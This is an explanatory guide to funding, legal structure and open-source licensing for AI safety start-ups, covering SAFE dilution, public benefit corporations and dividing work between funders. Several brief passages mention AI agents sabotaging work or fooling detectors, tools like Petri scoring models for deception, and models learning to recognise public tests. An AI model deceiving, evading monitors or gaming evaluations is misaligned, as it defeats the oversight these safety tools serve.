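Seldon Labs, which usually calls itself Seldon Lab, is a for-profit accelerator for AI security companies. It wanted five to ten teams for its second batch, and six were due to pitch at its demo day on 16 April 2026, according to its invitation. The $500,000 figure comes from Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*, an AI-written listing that doesn't give the size of the stake. A team should ask how large the stake is before planning a move to San Francisco.

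The Safe AI Fund belongs to Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator. It invests $100,000 at a maximum company valuation of $10 million, according to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston promised weekly office hours with each start-up. TIME's *Geoff Ralston* (2026) reports that the fund had backed nearly 30 companies by August 2026.

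Halcyon combines a nonprofit with a venture fund, so a founder needs to know which of the two is offering the money. Catalyze Impact, which runs the London incubation programme, also separates gifts from investments. Its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* has one group for donors with at least $15,000 to give and another for investors with at least $20,000 to invest. Nonprofits send proposals to the donors, and companies pitch to the investors.

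5050, a programme run by the venture fund Fifty Years, suits researchers who haven't decided whether to found a company. Its autumn 2025 programme took three or four hours a week, and participants could keep their jobs. Fifty Years promises "No equity, no fees, and no weird clauses," but it gets an early look at possible investments. It reports that alumni have started 78 companies, but these are in fields ranging from sailing boats to DNA sequencing, not just AI. Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* describes the newer AI track.

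Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, is a better choice for a team that already has a plan and some money. For six months, it gives three to six teams desks, help with hiring and introductions to funders. Most residents are nonprofits. Applications for the January 2027 cohort have closed.

### What Y Combinator's deal costs

Accelerators often invest through a SAFE (Simple Agreement for Future Equity). Carolynn Levy created it at Y Combinator in 2013, according to Y Combinator's *The SAFE*. The investor pays now and receives shares at the company's next priced round, in which new investors agree a price per share. Until then, a standard SAFE gives its holder no vote.

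Most SAFEs have a valuation cap, which is the highest company value that can be used to set the investor's share price. In a "post-money" SAFE, the investor's minimum stake is the amount invested divided by the cap. For example, $100,000 with a $10 million cap buys at least 1% of the company, counted after every SAFE has turned into shares but before the new investors' money arrives.

Y Combinator invests through two SAFEs. It pays $125,000 through the first for a fixed 7% of the company. The second, for $375,000, has no valuation cap of its own but has a "most favoured nation" clause, which gives Y Combinator the best terms the company offers any other SAFE investor between about the start of the batch and the priced round. Startup Intros' *Y Combinator F26* (2026) lists the same terms for the Fall 2026 batch.

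Suppose the best terms are a $10 million cap. The second SAFE then becomes $375,000 ÷ $10 million = 3.75% of the company. The company then sells new investors a 20% stake for $4 million, which reduces every earlier stake by a fifth.

| Owner | After the SAFEs convert | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 89.25% | 71.4% |
| Y Combinator, first SAFE | 7% | 5.6% |
| Y Combinator, second SAFE | 3.75% | 3% |
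| New investors | 0% | 20% |

Nathoo's own example assumes a $15 million cap, which makes the second SAFE worth 2.5% and leaves the founders with a larger share, 72.4%, after the same round.

Founders usually end up with less than either figure. The $10 million cap has to come from another investor's SAFE, and that investor also gets shares. An investor who paid $500,000 on those terms would take 5%, and the founders would have 67.4% after the round. New investors also tend to want shares set aside for future employees. A pool equal to 10% of the company after the round would bring the founders down to 59%.

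Under the most favoured nation clause, a company can give up much more equity for a small investment than the new investor receives. Suppose a company in the batch is selling SAFEs at a $15 million cap and then accepts $100,000 at a $10 million cap. The new investor gets 1%, and Y Combinator's second SAFE grows from 2.5% to 3.75%, so the company gives up 2.25% for $100,000. If it had sold the same SAFE before the clause took effect, it would have given up only 1%. The Safe AI Fund's standard cap is $10 million, and it also coaches founders on applying to Y Combinator. Founders who want money from both would do better to take the fund's first.

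Y Combinator's *Post-Money Safe User Guide* gives the example of a company that sells 15% through SAFEs, issues 8% in employee options and gives up 39.41% in its first priced round. Its original owners lose 52.62%. Mondaq's *Giving Away the Farm With SAFEs* advises founders to do the same calculation in a spreadsheet before they sign.

Whether Y Combinator's price is fair depends on how one counts the second SAFE. Walker (2025), in *The YC Deal Is Right in Line With Market SAFE Terms*, found that the median start-up raising $500,000 in 2025 sold 7%, and concluded that Y Combinator was in line with the market. However, 7% is only the fixed part of Y Combinator's stake. If the second SAFE converts at a $10 million cap, the total is 10.75%, about one and a half times the median. Founders give up the extra equity in exchange for the advice, the introductions and the name. Y Combinator also gets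 the right to invest in later rounds, but it charges no fees and commits its money on the day it accepts a company.

In May 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered every start-up in Y Combinator's current batch $2 million in credits for OpenAI's models in return for shares, according to Noqta's *OpenAI Offers YC Startups $2M in Tokens for Equity* (2026). OpenAI didn't disclose how large a stake it wanted. Some founders feared that OpenAI would copy their products. Blizine's *Sam Altman makes mic drop offer to every Y Combinator startup* responds that OpenAI could copy any paying customer's product, and that owning shares gives it a reason to want the start-up to succeed. That is a reasonable answer for a start-up that makes accounting software, but one that tests OpenAI's models would be partly owned by the company it evaluates.

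### A $500,000 grant instead

A charity might offer the same start-up $500,000, take no shares and require open code. The founders would own the whole company until the priced round. After it, they would own 80%, compared with 71.4% under the Y Combinator deal.

The founders' stake could still be worth less with the grant. Under the Y Combinator deal, the round values the company at $20 million, so their 71.4% is worth about $14.3 million on paper. With the grant, they hold 80%, which is worth the same if the company is valued at $17.85 million, about 11% less. If having to make the code open lowers the valuation by more than that, their stake would have been worth more with Y Combinator. A US company may also owe tax on a grant, though research spending usually offsets much of it.

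Founders may reasonably accept a lower valuation in order to release a monitor that every AI developer should run. The decision is harder for a start-up whose only product is the code it must release, because new investors may refuse to invest at any price. The founders' 80% stake would then be worth little or nothing.

### What new investors check

In a priced round, lawyers check that the company owns what it claims to own. Several kinds of investor buy shares in safety companies at this stage. Sequent, a London start-up whose tool searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules, raised $2.2 million from backers including Jaan Tallinn's fund Metaplanet, according to *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026). Britain's state investor, Sovereign AI, offers £1 million to £10 million and time on public supercomputers. Charitable foundations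 and the Alignment Project can also buy shares.

Under the National Venture Capital Association's template, a company must declare that it used no government or university money to develop its technology and that its products contain no copyleft code, apart from any exceptions it lists. Most safety start-ups that have received grants will have exceptions to list.

| What the lawyers find | Why it worries an investor | What the company can offer |
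|---|---|---|
| A grant that required open code | Competitors can use that code for free | A list of what is open and what customers pay for instead |
| Copyleft code inside the product | The company may have to publish its own source code when it distributes the product | A replacement for that component |
| A US government licence | An agency may not need to buy the product | Private customers, and records of what federal money paid for |
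| A permanent licence to an AI company that gave research credits | A likely customer already has the code | Later versions written without the credits |
| Early code from a founder's previous job | The employer may own it | A signed release from the employer |

An investor may accept these exceptions if they are small and on the list. The investor is less likely to accept one found after the deal closes, because the company will have made a false statement in a contract.

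The evidence that government rights deter investors is weak. The energy companies in Howell's study found it easier to raise venture capital after a federal grant, even though the government kept a licence to their inventions. A requirement to release work as open source goes further, since it helps competitors as well as agencies. IBM still paid about $34 billion in 2019 for Red Hat, which gives away its source code and sells support, but few safety start-ups will have customers who depend on them as much as Red Hat's did.

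British state funders don't necessarily prefer openness. Sovereign AI's *Request for Founders* asks, as a private investor would, for materials start-ups that "generate defensible IP".

### What a public benefit corporation protects

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may put safety ahead of profit but don't have to. Delaware, where most US start-ups that want venture capital register, requires a PBC's directors to balance three things: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit named in its founding document.

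This gives directors a defence they can use in a sale. Suppose a company that monitors AI agents receives two offers. An AI developer offers $60 million and plans to stop serving everyone else, while a security firm offers $50 million and will keep all the customers. Directors selling an ordinary Delaware company for cash generally have to seek the best price, but a PBC's directors have much more freedom to take the $50 million.

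They are also free to take the $60 million. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balanced the competing interests, so a customer who loses the monitor or a member of the public can't. In a private company, those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but Delaware doesn't require it to publish the report.

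A PBC can also become an ordinary company if its board and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve. Founders with 71.4% could block this on their own. After two more rounds that each sold 20%, they would have 45.7% and would need other shareholders to vote with them.

Founders who want stronger protection can give a separate nonprofit a special share that carries a veto over a sale of the company or changes to its purpose. They should do this before the first priced round, while they still have enough votes to approve it. Some investors will refuse to invest in a company with such a share.

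### How a nonprofit can own or spin out a company

A nonprofit that develops something saleable can remain a nonprofit and either own a company that pays it dividends or license its work to a separate company at a fair price. In either case, the nonprofit and the company need their own boards, accounts and contracts, so that the nonprofit's money doesn't subsidize the company's investors.

A fair price is what an unrelated buyer would pay, whatever the nonprofit spent on the work. If the director of a US nonprofit leaves to found a company and pays $100,000 for rights worth $300,000, the director must repay the $200,000 difference and owes a 25% tax on it, or $50,000. A further tax of 200% applies if the director doesn't repay the difference in time. The nonprofit can reduce the risk by having board members with no stake in the company set the price, using evidence from similar deals and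 recording their reasons. The IRS then has to show that the price was wrong.

The price of the licence can include shares or a percentage of sales, which helps when the company has no cash. The licence should let the nonprofit keep using and publishing its own work, and it should end if the company stops offering the product. Investors will probably ask for exclusive rights, which tax law makes hard for a research charity to grant.

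Publishing the research code under a permissive licence is often simpler for the nonprofit. The new company can then build its product on that code, as any other company can, and it owns whatever it adds. The nonprofit has to price only what it doesn't give to everyone, such as private data or its staff's time.

### Organisations that chose or changed their form

Investors' needs can substantially reshape a safety organisation, as they did at OpenAI. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a subsidiary in 2019 that limited investors' profits. In December 2024 it said it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* (2025) reported that a group of former employees and outside experts had urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that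 the nonprofit would stay in control. That October it finished converting the subsidiary to a public benefit corporation and removed the limit on investors' profits.

The objectors therefore got part of what they wanted, though we can't tell from the timing alone how much their letter contributed. They could appeal to state officials because those officials supervise charities. A start-up that had never had a nonprofit parent would not have faced this check.

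Seldon Lab chose to be a for-profit public benefit corporation (PBC). On a page raising money for Seldon, co-founder Esben Kran argues that it has a far greater effect than a similar nonprofit accelerator would, because the companies it helps can grow so large. Seldon also says it helped start-ups in its first batch re-register as PBCs to put their safety mission into their legal documents, and stopped a "predatory investor" from joining one of them. Kran estimated an up to 40% chance that this investor would have destroyed the start-up's mission within two years, but didn't explain how he reached that number.

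The Safe AI Forum, which organises international meetings on AI risk and has no connection with Ralston's fund, changed its legal form without selling anything. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), it began as a project inside FAR.AI, its fiscal sponsor, and then became an independent nonprofit. Moving from one charity to another is the easiest kind of spin-out because the work stays with a charity. A sponsored project that wants to become a company has to agree a fair price with its sponsor.

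Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, is a public benefit corporation. The Delphi Podcast cites it as an example of Halcyon's career grants leading people into interpretability research. A person can therefore receive a grant before choosing a legal form for an organization. Anthropic later invested in Goodfire as part of a $50 million round in 2025. Holding shares doesn't by itself entitle Anthropic to Goodfire's methods, but a company partly owned by an AI developer should decide what unpublished research its investors may see.

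### Pressure to drop research

Seldon Lab says one of the most likely ways its programme could fail is that companies drift away from the most important safety problems despite its guidance. TIME reports that Ralston's team at the Safe AI Fund became "a little less optimistic" about making a difference, and that the fund then began to focus more on catastrophic risks. Neither account gives the number of companies that drifted or shows that investors caused the drift.

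A company that raises $4 million may spend it in 18 months, and long-term research will look expensive when the next investors want sales. The founders could put that research in a separate nonprofit with its own grants. If they keep it in the company, they should agree on a research budget with investors before the round closes and have the board report on it every year.

### A sale to an AI developer

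Many buyers of AI security companies have been cybersecurity firms. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera. Such buyers usually want to sell the product to as many customers as possible, whereas an AI developer may want it only for its own models.

Investors and founders can disagree about an offer because investors normally get their money back first. The company in the example above raised $500,000 from Y Combinator and $4 million from new investors. If an AI developer buys it for $5 million, the investors can take $4.5 million and leave $500,000 for the founders, who own 71.4%. At $200 million, the founders would get about $143 million and may be the ones who want to sell. Many agreements include a "drag-along" clause, which lets a specified majority of shareholders force the rest to accept a sale.

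A developer can also hire a company's staff and license its technology without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a PBC, and reportedly paid it about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection remained a separate company with the same name and public purpose, but it lost most of the people who had built its models.

Before a sale, a safety company can give customers licences that continue under a new owner. It can also deposit its source code with a third party, which releases the code to customers if the company stops supporting them. Founders who care most about the method reaching every developer should publish it early, because no buyer can withdraw it afterwards. All of these steps will probably lower the price a buyer will pay.

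### When the company fails

If a company runs out of money, its intellectual property goes up for sale to pay its debts. The proceeds go first to lenders and suppliers, then to investors with SAFEs or preferred shares, and last to founders. Code the company released under an open licence stays available to everyone. Under US bankruptcy law, customers can usually keep using software they have licensed, but nobody has to fix it.

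Secret material is a bigger worry for a safety company. Suppose the company goes bankrupt while holding 400 unpublished test questions and a program that generates attacks on AI models. The official handling the bankruptcy has to raise money for the creditors, and the highest bidder might be a developer that wants to train on the questions or a stranger who wants the attacks. A promise of secrecy in the company's mission statement may not bind the buyer. It is safer for a nonprofit to own such material from the start and license it to the company on terms that end the licence if the company becomes insolvent. US courts don't always enforce such clauses, so the nonprofit should also keep the master copy and give the company access only while it is running a test.

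## Dividing a project into open and owned parts when several funders pay

A group with several funders can usually satisfy all of them by dividing its project into modules that it can release or withhold separately, and charging each module to one funder. It should divide the project before signing the first agreement. If a charity pays for code that the founders have promised to investors, one side will have to give something up.

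A five-person company might have a one-year budget of $1.2 million, with $300,000 from a charity that requires open outputs, $500,000 from a federal research grant, and $400,000 from investors. It might be building a dataset of AI agents' actions, a code library for training detectors of sabotage, a tool that measures how well detectors work, and a hosted monitoring service.

### List the modules and what each one needs

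That list of four leaves out the trained detector that the monitoring service runs and the secret test cases that the company keeps out of models' training data. The company could release or withhold each separately. People often forget modules that nobody writes as code, such as model weights, labels and customers' logs.

The company should list each module's dependencies beside it. The detector needs the dataset and the training library, the service needs the detector, and the evaluation tool needs test cases. A closed module can depend on an open one if the licence allows it, but nobody outside the company can use an open module that depends on a closed one.

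An engineer can check that the open modules work on their own by installing them on a clean computer with no access to the company's private files and working through the tutorial. If the evaluation tool stops because it can't find the secret test cases, the company can write 50 sample cases and publish them with the tool.

### Keep the money and the code apart

Before signing, the company should save a dated copy of its background IP and attach the same list of files and versions to all three agreements. Funders may already ask for documents that can record how the project is divided into modules. Foresight Institute, for example, requires successful applicants to supply an itemised budget and a project plan. If the budget has a line for each module, it shows the funder which modules it is and isn't paying for.

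Engineers can still mix the open and owned parts later by editing old files. Suppose the charity pays someone to improve a private program that the company wrote two years ago. The improvement is project IP, so the company has to release it, but the new lines may make no sense without the old ones. It is safer to put the new work in a separate file that runs without the private program.

Each module should have its own repository (the store that holds code and the history of its changes) and its own budget code, and staff should record their hours by module every week. When the company releases a module, it should copy the finished files into a new repository, because making the old one public would also publish its history, including any secret test case that someone added by mistake and later deleted.

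If two sponsors pay for one federal project, accounting for their money separately is "not a determining factor" in whether the government has patent rights, according to the eCFR. To fall outside those rights, the other sponsor's work has to be a separate project. The eCFR's example pairs a government project that expands scientific understanding of a field with an industry project that applies the new knowledge.

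The company therefore needs two research plans as well as two budget codes. The federal plan could cover how to measure the ways detectors fail, and the investors' plan could cover building a reliable service for customers.

### What each licence lets a competitor do

| Licence | Can a competitor sell a closed product built on the work? | Must it share its changes? | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Yes, if it keeps the copyright notice | No | No express terms |
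| Apache 2.0 | Yes, if it keeps the notices and marks the files it changed | No | Permission to use contributors' patents that the code needs |
| AGPL, with a paid alternative | Only with the paid licence, though it can charge for hosting an unmodified copy | Yes, with anyone who receives its version or uses it over a network | Also includes a patent licence |
| Restricted weight licence | Depends on the terms | Usually not | Varies |

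The MIT license is the simplest. It lets anyone copy, modify, distribute, sell and sublicense the software, as TechRepublic's *U.K.'s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform* explains. A competitor could put the training library into its own closed product without paying the company, as long as it included the license notice.

Apache 2.0 gives competitors nearly the same freedom but adds a patent licence, which covers the patents of both the company and outside contributors. A user who sues anyone claiming that the project infringes a patent loses that licence. If the company patents a training method and releases a library that uses it under Apache 2.0, it could still enforce the patent against a rival that wrote its own library using the same method.

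The AGPL extends copyleft to software that people use over a network, so a competitor that hosts a modified version has a reason to buy a second, paid licence. But an AI developer that modifies the evaluation tool for its own staff doesn't have to publish anything, so it has little reason to pay. Some developers ban AGPL code, as Google does in its published policy. They may buy the second licence for that reason, or they may never try the tool, even if it would have made their models safer.

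Developers often publish model weights under licences with restrictions not found in ordinary open-source licences. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 allows commercial use, but companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission. It also bans certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a model built on Llama to begin that model's name with "Llama". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, doesn't accept restrictions like these. A company that fine-tunes Llama with a charity's money may therefore be unable to meet a requirement to release its work as open source, since it can't remove Meta's terms. It can avoid this problem by choosing a base model with a permissive licence or getting the charity to agree to Meta's terms first.

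All these licences protect code less than they did a few years ago. ROOST, which promotes open safety tools, reports in *Navigating AI-assisted and agentic engineering in critical safety software* that AI companies and others have made prominent AI-assisted rewrites of open-source projects. It also discusses a future in which users have a model write them a custom version of an open project, using the original as a reference. Whether such a rewrite infringes copyright will depend on how much it copies, and a competitor may not need to copy much. A small company shouldn't base its forecasts on AGPL licence sales unless a customer has already offered to pay.

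### Contributors, and why a release is permanent

Outside contributors own the copyright in the code they send the company, unless they or their employers have agreed otherwise. This causes little trouble under MIT or Apache 2.0, because those licenses let anyone, including the company, put the contributions into closed products. Under the AGPL, a volunteer who fixes 40 lines can prevent the company from selling a closed version that includes those lines.

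A contributor licence agreement lets the company release a volunteer's contribution under other licences, including paid ones, while the volunteer normally keeps the copyright. Many projects use the lighter Developer Certificate of Origin, which confirms that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The certificate isn't enough for a company that sells a second licence.

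Some volunteers will refuse to sign because the agreement gives the company rights to the code that they don't have themselves. Researchers at AI developers may need approval from their employers' lawyers. If the company values these people's help more than licence fees, Apache 2.0 is the better choice. If it wants the fees, it should require the agreement from the first outside contribution, because finding 30 contributors three years later is slow and some won't answer.

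No one can recall a version released under an open licence. Apache 2.0 and the AGPL make the copyright permission irrevocable for people who follow the terms. The MIT licence doesn't mention revocation, but an owner who tried to revoke it would face users who had relied on it and copies the owner couldn't trace. The owner can change the terms only for later versions. In 2023 HashiCorp moved Terraform, its widely used tool for managing servers, to a licence that restricts competing products. Other developers took the last open version and continued it as OpenTofu, a free competitor to Terraform.

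### Three organisations that released part of their work

UK AISI open-sourced Inspect, its toolkit for testing AI models, in May 2024. It chose the MIT licence to build trust and encourage participation, according to OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). Sharing tests could also remove a lot of duplicated work. When UK AISI and its partners released dozens of ready-made tests, Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same tests without peer review.

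On 18 June 2026 UK AISI also published a guide to the systems around Inspect, such as those for running untrusted code and auditing calls to model providers. Its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes this as opening its methods and infrastructure "where we can", so that other evaluators don't have to start from zero. By then Inspect had more than 240 contributors, up from just over 50 in late 2024. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR had built its evaluation platform on Inspect.

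UK AISI keeps its most sensitive tests private. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and draws on privately developed question sets in chemistry and biology, each with more than 280 questions. UK AISI's experience is good evidence that a permissive licence can spread a tool, but because UK AISI has no investors, it offers little evidence of how a company would make money from one.

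Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. Petri uses one AI model to hold simulated conversations with the model under test and another to score the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic first ran it on 14 models with 111 scenarios, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. Later in 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people across the industry would see the results as neutral and credible. This was sensible because Petri ranks Anthropic's models against competitors'.

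Anthropic still has a larger internal audit, and *Petri*, an online page of notes about the tool, describes Petri 2.0 as a smaller public version of it. The internal audit includes a reference library and tools connected to a real sandbox, according to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, whereas Petri simulates its tools. In its announcements, Anthropic explains why it released Petri but not why it kept the rest private. One possible reason is that models can learn to recognise public tests, a problem that Petri 2.0 was partly meant to reduce.

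Of the three, **Goodfire** is the closest to a start-up deciding what to sell. In January 2025 it released two sparse autoencoders, models that break a language model's internal activity into "features" that often match recognisable concepts. Goodfire said in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* that the purpose was to speed up interpretability research. The same autoencoders powered Ember, the hosted service Goodfire had announced a few weeks earlier.

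Goodfire released the larger autoencoder's weights under Meta's Llama licence but directed users to Ember for the labels explaining each feature, according to Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*. It also removed harmful features, mostly related to graphic descriptions of crime, but let safety researchers request them. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that the company removed about 3.5% of features from the larger autoencoder and 30% from the smaller one, including "dead" features.

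Goodfire had retired that API by February 2026. It now sells Silico, a research platform that began as an internal tool and costs businesses $1,000 a month per user, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Its custom research projects can cost more than $1 million. It also plans discounts and grants for safety researchers. Goodfire found other things to charge for despite releasing the models, but it has raised far more money than most safety start-ups and could afford to change products.

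### When the withheld part makes the rest useful

A project that is only partly released can be open in name only. A group can give away the parts that attract users but keep the one module those users need, so the "open" project serves mainly as advertising.

Goodfire's release was open to this criticism at first, because an autoencoder without labels gives researchers thousands of numbered features and no quick way to know which one relates to deception. But the weights were public, so other people could work out the labels. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* reports that in late 2025 Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research, added AI-written labels, dashboards and its own hosting for the larger autoencoder. It later added steering, which means changing the model's behaviour by turning features up or down. Researchers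 could still use Neuronpedia's service after Goodfire closed its own.

The rebuilding took most of a year and needed an organisation with enough computing power to run a large model. It also couldn't restore the features that Goodfire had removed. A researcher who wants to detect violent content may need those features, and would still have to ask Goodfire for them or train a new autoencoder.

Inspect is useful without UK AISI's secret questions, because METR and Apollo Research run their own tests on it, but outsiders can't check UK AISI's biology results. Petri also works without Anthropic's internal audit, but Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* says that running a full set of more than 170 scenarios takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend". It also warns that model providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests. So an independent tester with open code can still depend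 on the companies whose models it tests.

The criticism is right when outsiders can't do the advertised job with the released parts and can't rebuild the missing ones at a reasonable cost. It applies to code that only works with its owner's paid service and to a training library whose only suitable data is private. A group can check for this before release by giving the open modules to an outside researcher for a week. It should also publish a list of what it has withheld and why, because keeping a test set private is much easier to defend when the group says so upfront than when users discover it.

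### Dividing the $1.2 million

The five-person company can pay for its work as follows. Each employee costs $160,000 a year.

| | Charity | Federal grant | Investors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $200,000 | $360,000 | $240,000 | $800,000 |
| Computing | $75,000 | $80,000 | $95,000 | $250,000 |
| Overheads | $25,000 | $60,000 | $65,000 | $150,000 |
| **Total** | **$300,000** | **$500,000** | **$400,000** | **$1,200,000** |

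The charity in this example limits overheads to 10% of direct costs, as Foresight does, so it can pay at most $27,500 towards them. If the three funders shared overheads in proportion to their direct costs, investors would pay about $48,000. They pay $65,000 instead, so they subsidise the open work by about $17,000. The founders should explain this to the investors before they find it in the accounts.

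The company then gives each module one source of money and one set of terms.

| Module | Paid for by | Terms | What the company can still sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Charity | CC BY 4.0 | New data that it collects later with other money |
| Training library | Charity | Apache 2.0 | Installation and support |
| Evaluation tool, with sample cases | Federal grant | AGPL, with a paid alternative | Licences for closed products, and support |
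| Monitoring service, with the trained detector and secret test cases | Investors | Closed; customers get access by contract | Subscriptions and private testing |

The service can use the dataset if it gives credit, and the training library if it keeps the notices. Because the company owns the evaluation tool's code, the service can also use that tool without following the AGPL, provided every outside contributor has signed the agreement. Investors' money has to pay for the secret test cases, because the charity would require the company to release them, and a federal agency would have the right to use and perhaps publish them.

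A competitor can download the dataset and the library and train its own detector. It won't have the company's trained detector, test cases or experience with customers, but a capable team could probably offer something similar within months. The company can therefore offer investors a head start and a well-run service but not exclusive control of the method, and some investors will decline for that reason.

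The federal government has little reason to buy the evaluation tool, because the grant already gives it a licence. It has no such rights in the monitoring service if no federal money paid for any of it, so an agency would have to subscribe. The company would need 50 subscribers paying $2,000 a month to bring in $1.2 million a year and replace its whole budget.

The AGPL is the most doubtful choice here. If no business has offered to buy a closed licence by the time the tool is ready, the company should release it under Apache 2.0. More developers would then try it, and some might become subscribers.

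This division also passes the test for real openness, because an outsider can use the released modules to train a detector and measure how well it works. The division would fail the test if the company kept the dataset and released only the library.

### When two funders' terms conflict

Suppose the charity, like Google.org, bars patents on anything its money produces. In April, a researcher working on the charity-funded training library thinks of a way to train detectors that agents can't easily fool. She first makes it work in July, during the federal project, so it is a subject invention that the company must disclose to the agency. But filing a patent application would break the charity's terms.

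The sign of this problem is that an invention's idea and first successful test fall under different budget codes, so the company can catch it by asking employees for both codes on the invention report form. The simplest remedy is to ask the agency not to file for a patent, then decline title and publish the method. If investors want the patent, the company needs a written waiver from the charity before it files. The company could also have avoided the problem by turning down money that came with a patent ban, as the Cooperative AI Foundation let applicants do.

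An engineer paid from the charity's budget spends three weeks writing a connector that feeds customers' logs into the monitoring service. The charity has now paid about $9,200 for code in the investors' private repository. The charity's terms require the company to release that code as open source, but the investors expect it to be exclusive.

If someone changed a private repository in a week when they were charging their time to the charity, the charity may have paid for private code. Comparing timesheets with the history of changes each month would reveal this. If the connector is of little value to competitors, the company should release it and add it to the list of open code that it gives investors. Otherwise it can ask for the charity's written consent to move the $9,200 to the investors' budget and spend the same amount on the dataset or the library. It needs that consent because changing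 the accounts doesn't by itself cancel a duty that came with the money.

The problem is worse if the founders have already told investors that the company has exclusive rights to the code. They should correct the statement before the investment closes, because afterwards they may have to renegotiate the deal. Even then, the company cannot make code exclusive after releasing it.

**The same work charged twice.** An engineer spends all of March on the evaluation tool, at a cost of about $13,300. The company charges the whole month to the federal grant, then lists the same month in its report to the charity as work on "evaluation data". This can easily happen by mistake when one person writes the federal reports and another writes the charity's.

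The clearest sign that funders are paying twice for the same work is a person whose time totals more than 100% of a month across all funders. Another is the same result appearing as a finished deliverable in two reports. In its answers to CLARA applicants, DARPA warned that the government "will not pay for the same work performed on multiple awards". DARPA let an organisation join several proposals but required it to document how its work on each differed.

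Two funders can share the cost of one task if both know about the arrangement and together pay no more than the task costs. If the company has already charged both in full, it should return the extra money or credit it to the funder's next payment, correct both reports and tell both funders. It should act quickly if federal money is involved, because a company that knowingly overcharges the government can owe three times the loss plus penalties. A five-person company would prevent most of these mistakes by keeping everyone's hours in one shared spreadsheet and having the same person check it before any report goes out.
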